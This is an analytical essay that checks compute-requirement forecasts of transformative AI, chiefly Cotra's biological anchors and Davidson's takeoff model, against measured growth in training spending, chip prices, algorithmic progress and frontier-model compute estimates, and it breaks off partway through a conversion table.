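# Checking compute-requirement models of AI timelines against recent frontier models

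## What compute-requirement models predict and which parts can be tested

Compute-requirement models forecast when very powerful artificial intelligence will arrive. Forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then project how much developers will be able to buy each year. The predicted arrival date is the first year in which developers can buy enough. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the best-known version in 2020, but the idea is older. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were comparing computers with the brain in the 1980s and 1990s. Since 2020, developers have trained several generations of far larger AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so we can now check some of the assumptions behind the forecasts.

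The literature counts computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one AI system. These totals are so large that forecasters mostly work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10²³. Most of these forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) has in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

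### From inputs to a date

One inequality sits under all the training-based forecasts. Transformative AI becomes trainable in the first year in which

**spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress ≥ compute requirement**

Spending is the most money any developer will put into a single training run, and FLOP per dollar depends on the price and speed of chips. Multiplying the two gives training compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance; when researchers learn to get the same result from half the compute, this factor doubles. Multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a stated base year gives effective compute. The compute requirement is the training compute needed for transformative AI using the algorithms of that base year, which is 2020 in Cotra's case. Forecasters usually state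 it as a probability distribution because nobody knows it to within several orders of magnitude.

A toy calculation shows how a date comes out. The blogger Scott Alexander's walk-through of Cotra's report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, supplies round numbers. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the requirement is 10³³ FLOP, a middling estimate, then training transformative AI in 2020 would have cost 10¹⁶ dollars, or ten quadrillion. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and the sum to double every two years from then on. She expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years, and the compute needed for a fixed performance to halve every two to three years. With 2.5 years for that last figure as well, the inputs grow like this:

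| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 16 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 64 | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 256 | 1.2 × 10³³ |

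The forecast is about 2040, when effective compute passes the required 10³³ FLOP. Because effective compute grows exponentially, even large disagreements about the requirement change the forecast date fairly little. Effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year, with 0.5 doublings from spending and 0.4 each from hardware and algorithms. One order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so a requirement ten times larger delays the date by only about two and a half years.

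However, spending cannot keep doubling for long. Cotra capped it at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once spending reaches such a cap, growth drops to about 0.8 doublings a year, and each further order of magnitude takes four years instead of two and a half. Her median of 2052 is later than the toy answer partly because of this cap, partly because she also limited hardware and algorithmic gains, and partly because the midpoint of her requirement is above 10³³ FLOP.

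Alexander tested how sensitive the full model is to its settings by changing several at once. He reweighted Cotra's hypotheses, cut the spending cap to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2%, sped up algorithmic progress and slowed the fall in chip prices. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did not do much. The model could still be quite sensitive to each setting alone, because faster algorithms bring the date forward while a tighter budget pushes it back, and these effects partly cancel.

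### The models and their dates

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance that some developer could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, 15% by 2036, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The model itself could arrive later if data or regulation delayed it, or sooner if someone found a cheaper way to develop it. Cotra guessed that these two corrections roughly cancel at the median, and rounded it to 2050.

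Cotra starts from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation. A quantity from biology used as a starting point for estimating the compute requirement is called a biological anchor. Her central estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she allows a machine ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the machine needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. A neural network that used this much computation and was built like the networks of 2020 would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A scaling rule fitted to existing networks then gives the number of training data points it needs.

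The remaining variable is the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time one training data point covers before it yields a learning signal. Alexander's illustration is that playing a slot machine produces a result in a second, while starting a company might take ten years to produce one. Making the horizon a thousand times longer also raises the training compute a thousandfold. Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long versions. It moves the median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. Three further hypotheses are based on other biological quantities.

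| Hypothesis | What it rests on | Central requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 (10²⁴ FLOP), raised by about three orders of magnitude | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, learning signal within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
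| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, signal within hours or days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, signal after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | no estimate | 10% |

The medium-horizon value in the table is halfway between Cotra's short and long figures. Alexander uses rounder and somewhat lower numbers for the short, medium and long horizons: 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶. Each weight is Cotra's probability that the hypothesis describes the smallest amount of compute that would have sufficed with 2020 algorithms. She says the weights depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses together have 35% of the weight, so the 50% mark falls roughly in the middle of the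 medium-horizon hypothesis. The last 10% has a large effect on the late end of the timeline, because Cotra assumes that in those cases no transformative AI arrives this century.

Critics have attacked the anchors themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method and expected AI earlier. Alexander illustrates the worry in Astral Codex Ten with a parable: a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and concludes that people will travel through space once they can build ships that large. The moon's size is a real quantity, but it has nothing to do with space travel. Alexander was also uneasy that four of Cotra's six hypotheses gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the dates that forecasting sites and expert surveys had reached by other means. The toy calculation partly explains this. If each order of magnitude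 of compute adds two to four years, estimates that differ by a factor of a million can still give dates within a couple of decades of each other, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, started from a similar compute requirement, but his model lets partly capable AI take over some of the research and speed up the growth of the inputs, which Cotra sets in advance. His 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* focuses on the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, and counts it as readily automatable if automation would be profitable and organisations could do the necessary engineering within a year. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed for these two levels of AI. If the requirement for full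 automation is held fixed, a narrower gap means full automation comes later, because early systems have less time to help with research. The model's median date for full automation is about 2043, while the interactive version, which the research organisation Epoch helped to build, reaches it around 2040.

Epoch's own Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates the compute requirement from the prediction error of language models rather than from biology. This error falls along a measured curve as developers add parameters and data, and the part they can remove this way is the reducible loss. The smaller the reducible loss, the more text a judge has to read before telling the model's writing from a person's. A system whose output stayed indistinguishable from human work over the full length of a scientific paper could presumably stand in for the scientist who writes the paper, and extrapolating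 the curve gives the training compute needed to reach that point. The result is an upper bound on the requirement, because a system might do the job well long before its text became indistinguishable. Forecasters still have to combine it with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to get a date.

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as the human brain is estimated to perform. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain at about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil used an estimate of about 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected a $1,000 machine to match it around 2020, with a computer passing for human in conversation by 2029. These forecasts concern the computation needed to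 run a mind, while the later models concern the much larger amount needed to train one. Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ten times what Cotra allows for running a transformative model, but a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would take that machine about 300,000 years.

Forecasters still use a compute requirement in 2026, though some no longer base it on biology. The AI Futures Model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The model uses METR time horizons to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. A METR time horizon, named after the organisation that measures it, is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled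 human would take. It differs from Cotra's similarly named effective horizon length, which describes training data and does not directly measure performance.

These dates refer to somewhat different events. The median year for being able to afford to train an AI that would transform the economy is 2052, the median for AI that can do virtually all cognitive work is 2043, and the year for a sufficiently fast desktop computer is 2020. Ranking the forecasts by date is therefore little help in judging which had the better theory.

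### What the record can test

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that events had mostly supported the assumptions in Cotra's report that contemporaries had challenged, but that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Both judgements can be true because the date comes from multiplying several numbers, and one bad number is enough to make it wrong. A backtest, which compares an earlier forecast with what has happened since, therefore has to test each number separately. It can use three kinds of evidence: how fast the inputs grew, what AI models could do at a given training compute, and non-arrival, the fact that transformative AI has not appeared at the compute already used.

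Predictions about input growth can be tested directly. Whether anyone had spent $1 billion on a training run by 2025 is a factual question, with some ambiguity over accounting, and the answer does not depend on views about the brain. Chip prices can be checked in much the same way. Algorithmic progress takes more interpretation, because someone must choose which level of performance to hold fixed, but researchers have measured it too. All this evidence concerns only the left-hand side of the inequality. If spending had grown twice as fast as Cotra expected, the forecast date would be earlier, but the probability of the evolution hypothesis would not change.

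A model's capability at a given level of training compute is indirect evidence about how much compute transformative AI requires. Cotra noted that her framework implied AI systems of 2020 should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and found this not obviously inconsistent with what people observed. This implication is hard to test because nobody has a scale that measures both bees and language models. Her expectations about short-horizon training are easier to test. She thought it likely that networks trained this way could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable human labour, including some customer service and routine programming. If such networks can do work that takes people days, the short-horizon hypothesis becomes more plausible. How much more depends on whether that work resembles what transformative AI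 would have to do. Someone who favours the long-horizon hypothesis can reply that transformative AI would need to learn an unfamiliar field over months, and that days-long programming tasks do not demonstrate this skill.

Required compute may be many orders of magnitude away from observed compute, and extrapolating that far makes sense only if capability rises fairly smoothly with the inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety planning, adopts the explicit working assumption that general capability will not make large jumps if compute and research effort increase relatively gradually. This is reasonable, and many forecasters assume the same, but a backtest that relies on the assumption does not test it. Davidson's model also has a measurement problem. As the *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges, the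 share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform mostly can't be measured straightforwardly today, so observers can agree on every benchmark score and still dispute whether that share has reached 20%.

Cotra's 2020 model already counted the absence of transformative AI as evidence. The largest training run she knew of was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, which used about 10²³ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, or at least one with massive economic impact. So she assigned zero probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis, and almost none under the others. Training runs have since grown larger, so the same adjustment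 can now be applied to higher compute requirements.

This inference rests on two assumptions. The first is that developers used the compute in roughly the right way, because a requirement is the amount that would suffice for a well-chosen training run, not for any run of that size. The second is that the effects have had time to show. Davidson points out that regulation or scarce physical equipment may delay economic signs until long after the capabilities behind them appear, so a flat growth rate in one year is poor evidence about what the newest systems could do. Non-arrival can also rule out only low requirements, because requirements of 10³⁵ FLOP and 10⁴¹ FLOP both imply that every training run so far would fall short.

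## Forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress against the record

Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, mainly because algorithms improved faster, but estimates of the gap differ. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) compares the original settings of Davidson's interactive model with growth rates that Epoch measured later. It gives a forecast of about 2.5x a year and an observed rate of about 12x. Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten draws on Crox's work but gives 3.6x and 10.7x.

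| Growth per year | Forecast, Alexander | Observed, Alexander | Forecast, Crox | Observed, Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 2.0x | 4x to 5x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x | 1.2x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 2.5x | 12x |

A factor of 1.3x means growth of 30% a year. Each of the two forecasts for training compute is the total divided by its algorithmic part.

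The two accounts nearly agree about algorithms, so the gap between their totals comes from training compute. Crox lists the settings in Davidson's interactive model that produce the lower forecast: world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used for training grows about 55%. These multiply to 1.9x. Research inputs to software grow 18% a year, and each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which adds a factor of a little over 1.2x. The product is about 2.3x, and population growth and slow hardware improvement account for most of the rest of the forecast. Cotra's own growth rates for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5x. Alexander attributes faster growth to the forecasters, 3.6x, perhaps because Cotra expected a much steeper rise before 2025.

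The observed totals differ because Epoch's estimates, as Crox notes, do not fit together. Epoch estimated that spending grew 2.6x a year and training compute 4.6x, but separately estimated that hardware improved only 35% a year. Multiplying 2.6 by 1.35 gives 3.5x, close to Alexander's number, while Crox used the higher measured growth of training compute. Crox also notes that the hardware estimate is sensitive to the exact years measured.

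Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in Alexander's numbers and a little over half in Crox's. By Crox's numbers, Davidson's forecast of computing power also had a large error.

### Spending, chip prices and the length of training runs

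Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. At her prices, AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP cost around $1 million, so she expected a thousandfold rise in five years. Epoch put the largest run of 2023 at about $60 million. If spending then grew 2.5x a year, the rate Crox uses, it reached roughly $375 million in 2025, and her forecast was too high by a factor of less than three, or about one year's growth. Her implied forecast for training compute, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, looks more accurate, since two years of growth at 4x from GPT-4's roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 5 × 10²⁶.

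Other forecasters did much worse, even though they had two more years of evidence. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Epoch's inputs with answers from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on such questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million, which was below Epoch's estimate for 2023. They expected spending to grow about 6% to 11% a year up to 2050, and the experts expected about 6% to 20%. Spending has grown about 150% a year so far, though forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet.

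The low forecasts were sensible at the time because training costs seemed stuck near $10 million, technology companies were cutting budgets, and text data looked scarce. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model. Forecasters who gave higher numbers pointed to competition between wealthy companies, and this argument held up best. Epoch's 2023 default range of 34% to 91% growth a year was also too low.

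There has been little time to test Cotra's forecast that spending growth would slow after 2025 to a doubling every two years. At that pace a training run would cost $181 billion in 2040, while at 2.5x a year it would cost that much before 2031. Crox thinks the recent pace can last only until around 2030. After that, a developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next model, and about as much again to serve customers. Cotra may therefore have underestimated growth in the late 2020s but still be roughly right about spending in 2040.

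Her chip-price forecast nearly matched Epoch's published estimate. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, which multiplies FLOP per dollar by 1.32 each year, and Epoch measured 1.35. If the true figure is closer to 1.6, the top of Crox's range, she underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of about three over six years. Davidson's interactive model was less accurate because hardware efficiency barely improves in the early years of its forecast.

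Alexander lists the length of training runs as a separate input that both forecasters ignored. Whether this was a mistake depends on what "spending" means. A developer that owns its chips can get twice the FLOP from the same hardware by running it for six months instead of three. If spending means the price of the chips and data centres, as in Alexander's account, the forecast needs another factor for the extra time. Cotra forecast the cost of computation for a single run, which rises with the run's length, so her figure already includes the extra time.

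The cost of the final training run also leaves out much of what developers spend. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to serving users. Cotra's variable is the right one for estimating which model a company can afford to train, but it is a poor measure of research spending, which affects the next input.

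### Algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by Hernandez and Brown (2020), which used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. EfficientNet, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. The compute required therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

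She also cited a trend in software for solving optimisation problems, where the time needed on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. She took halving times of 13 to 36 months from another researcher's summary of Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013).

Cotra then lengthened these times to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for ImageNet but not for a transformative model that did not exist. Progress on such a model would have to come indirectly, through improvements on other tasks, and might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was a lot of room for judgement in this adjustment and that some readers would shorten the times instead.

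That adjustment explains about 30% of the error, measured as the logarithmic gap between her 1.3x a year and 3x. The other 70% was already in the unadjusted ImageNet figure of 1.7x.

Alexander blames the choice of task. He reports that later research found the measured rate of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy by the late 2010s, and researchers had already found the large reductions in compute, while frontier tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra's requirement is for a system that nobody has trained, so the rate for hard tasks is more relevant.

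Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which the savings grew with the size of the training run. If matching a new method's run of C FLOP takes an old method C^1.1 FLOP, up to a constant, the saving is proportional to C^0.1. It rises by about a quarter with each order of magnitude, so it is about four times larger at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁰. An experiment on small image classifiers would miss most of this gain. Some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress therefore happens only because training runs are growing.

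Recent estimates of algorithmic progress in language models cluster around 3x a year. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three of them. Epoch found that the training compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what users pay to reach a given benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers looked only at open models, where profit margins matter less, and divided out falling hardware prices, which left about 3x a year.

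These three numbers are closer to each other than the evidence behind them justifies. Epoch's number is for training, Amodei's is an informed guess, and *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running trained models. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

Other methods give very different answers. Gundlach estimates only about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on a broad capability index. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slopes differ, and averaging them with subjective weights gives 60x a year.

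| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Halving time | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | Compute to train a transformative model | 1.3x | 30 months | 5x |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 18 months | 17x |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7x | 16 months | 23x |
| Epoch | Compute to reach a set language-model performance | 2.8x | 8 months | 510x |
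| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models at a set score | 3x | 7.6 months | 730x |
| Amodei | Informed guess for 2025 | 4x | 6 months | 4,100x |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a set capability score | 60x | 2 months | 47 billion x |

The last column assumes that each rate holds for six years, which is hard to believe for the bottom row. "Catch-up" progress measures the fall in compute needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached. Developers who are catching up may learn from the leader's methods or even its outputs, but whoever first trains a transformative model will have no leader to learn from. A high catch-up rate therefore does not necessarily bring the first such model much closer.

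Some of the remaining spread comes from differing definitions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms, while Gundlach's 1.6x excludes data improvements. Gundlach's figure is also close to the ImageNet rate, so Hernandez and Brown may have measured a real and fairly stable rate at which algorithms improve when little else changes. The broader measure is more useful for forecasting when someone can train a transformative model, because developers will use better data too.

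A single model can bring a large gain in training efficiency. Epoch AI describes three architecture changes that helped DeepSeek build V3, the best open model of its time, with a tenth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3, the next best. The same review says models usually become 3x cheaper to develop each year, but Epoch is not confident about that rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and found that training efficiency before fine-tuning had improved several times over each year, though he regards algorithmic progress as poorly understood. Crox points to sparse data, mixed evaluations and the difficulty of separating algorithms from data quality. He also raises the possibility that better algorithms do not simply multiply compute, in which case no single yearly factor describes them.

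Six years of progress at 3x a year, the central estimate, makes algorithms about 730 times as efficient, compared with about five times at 1.3x a year. The gap is a factor of 150, or a little over two orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude took about two and a half years on Cotra's schedule, so algorithms alone put the field more than five years ahead of it.

Compounding the growth rates over six years gives larger gaps. Alexander's rates give forecast growth of 2,200x against actual growth of 1.5 million x, and Crox's give 240x against 3 million x. The factor of 150 is fairer to Cotra than either comparison, because she forecast 2025 training compute at about the right level.

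### What a sensitivity analysis would have shown

Early critics noticed that much of the result depended on a few numbers. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, saw Cotra's model mainly as a restatement of Moore's Law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and denser chips. He also complained that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's Law but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two parameters.

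Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident. She had given the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but used single values for the chip-price halving time and algorithmic efficiency. Hobbhahn also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data.

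A formal sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how much the result changes. The toy calculation with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, which gave a date of about 2040, is simple enough to analyze this way by hand. In the table, spending stops growing when it reaches Cotra's cap of 1% of US GDP.

| Single change | Year effective compute reaches the requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
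| Spending grows 2.5x a year instead of 1.4x | 2038 |
| FLOP per dollar grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.3x | 2037 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7x a year instead of 1.3x | 2036 |
| Requirement 100 times lower | 2035 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year instead of 1.3x | 2030 |

Algorithmic progress moves the date most, by about ten years. Making the compute requirement a hundred times lower, which reflects a large disagreement about the brain, moves it by five years. Faster spending has little effect here because spending reaches the cap in about 2031.

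Which input matters most depends on the values one tries. When Hadshar put the tournament's inputs into Epoch's model, spending growth mattered most, and algorithmic progress mattered almost as much. The tournament forecasters expected spending to grow so slowly that a cap on it was unlikely to matter. The superforecasters' inputs moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065.

In 2020, however, 3x a year was not an established estimate that Cotra could have tested. Her sources gave halving times between 13 and 36 months, which produce dates from 2034 to 2041 in the toy calculation. A formal analysis would have shown that the input she had studied least could move the date by seven years, which was a good reason to study it more. It would also have given more probability to early dates, but the rate that forecasters now accept, a halving in under eight months, would still have been outside the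 range.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from 2023 comes closer to what Hobbhahn wanted. Users can adjust investment, hardware, algorithms and the compute requirement, and the model calculates a probability for each year. Epoch's default range for algorithmic progress, 1.6x to 4.5x a year, includes 3x. Its range for spending growth did not include the growth that followed, which shows that distributions help only if they are wide enough.

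*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that one bad parameter explains the failure. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to models that use more computation on each answer, which Cotra's inputs do not cover. The post also explains that multiplying rough guesses can work when their errors go in random directions, because the errors partly cancel. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, the product is wrong by a factor of about 4.6. But if one factor is wildly wrong, estimating the other four carefully does not fix the product. Growth rates are especially risky because an error that looks modest in one year compounds in every later year.

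In Alexander's comparison of growth rates, the smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one. They may share a cause, because the investment boom that paid for larger training runs probably sped up algorithmic research as well. To make Davidson's model reproduce algorithmic progress of 3x a year, Crox had to raise the growth of research inputs from 18% a year to 140%. Growth that fast is believable for computing power at least, since Epoch AI found that the total capacity of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, or grows about 130% a year, and companies use much of their capacity for experiments. A fall in investment would then slow both the growth of training runs and algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who varies the two independently will understate the chance of very early and very late dates.

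## Where recent frontier models fall on the compute-requirement scale

To compare a real model with Cotra's anchors, we need to know how many FLOP its developer used to train it and how much algorithmic progress since 2020 had reduced the compute needed for the same performance. Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. These estimates can be several times too high or too low, but the assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects the comparison far more.

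### How researchers estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, the total follows from a short formula:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, and Cotra notes that OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the calculation for those models counts only the active parameters.

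Without those details, researchers start from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%.

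Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how rough a compute estimate can be. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, about half of what Cotra had forecast for the largest run of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format usually used for training, so at full speed those hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Utilisation of 30% to 50% brings this down to between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁶. However, Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's total is about 5 × 10²⁶, which would need 57% utilisation. xAI may have done some of the training in a less precise but faster number format, or the estimate of chip hours may be too low. Epoch AI relied on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

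A third method infers compute from benchmark scores. Researchers fit a curve through models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches another model's score. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. These estimates can't be used to test how capability depends on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two, and Epoch advises leaving them out of such analyses.

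### Estimates from GPT-3 to Grok 4

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports about hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published size and data |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision estimate |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
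| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with Anthropic's earlier models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

Epoch's database grades its entries by how certain they are. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a speculative entry. The grade probably overstates the error in GPT-4's compute, because it describes whichever of a model's compute, size and training data is least certain. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4 between about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, just over twice GPT-3's compute, and 6.5 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4's, and neither end is believable.

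The GPT-4.5 figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for the main part of GPT-4.5's training, and a note suggests that the true cost was only slightly below Grok 4's. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, $200 million buys about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the figure in the table.

Developers occasionally rule out a compute figure for a model. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch estimates its training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

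Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Grok 3 was the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the largest training runs have not always produced the best models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. So Grok 4 shows how much compute a developer had used by mid-2025, but much of the evidence about what AI could do then comes from smaller runs.

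In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though developers have disclosed little about their newer models. Epoch's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000x in total. Extrapolating that growth from GPT-3 would put the largest runs of late 2026 at roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's compute, but this figure does not describe any particular model.

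### Converting to 2020 algorithms

Because Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, the conversion is

**effective compute = training compute × mᵗ**

where *m* is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress and *t* is the number of years since mid-2020. For Grok 4, *t* is 5.

Cotra expected the compute needed for a given performance to halve every 2.5 years, or twice in five years. At that rate, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 4 times as much. At 3x a year, the central estimate for language models, the factor over five years is 3⁵ = 243 and the result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 6x a year, which is higher than either Epoch's estimate or Amodei's guess, the factor is 7,776 and the result is 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The highest result is almost 2,000 times the lowest.

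| Model | Years since mid-2020 | At 1.3x a year | At 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²³ |
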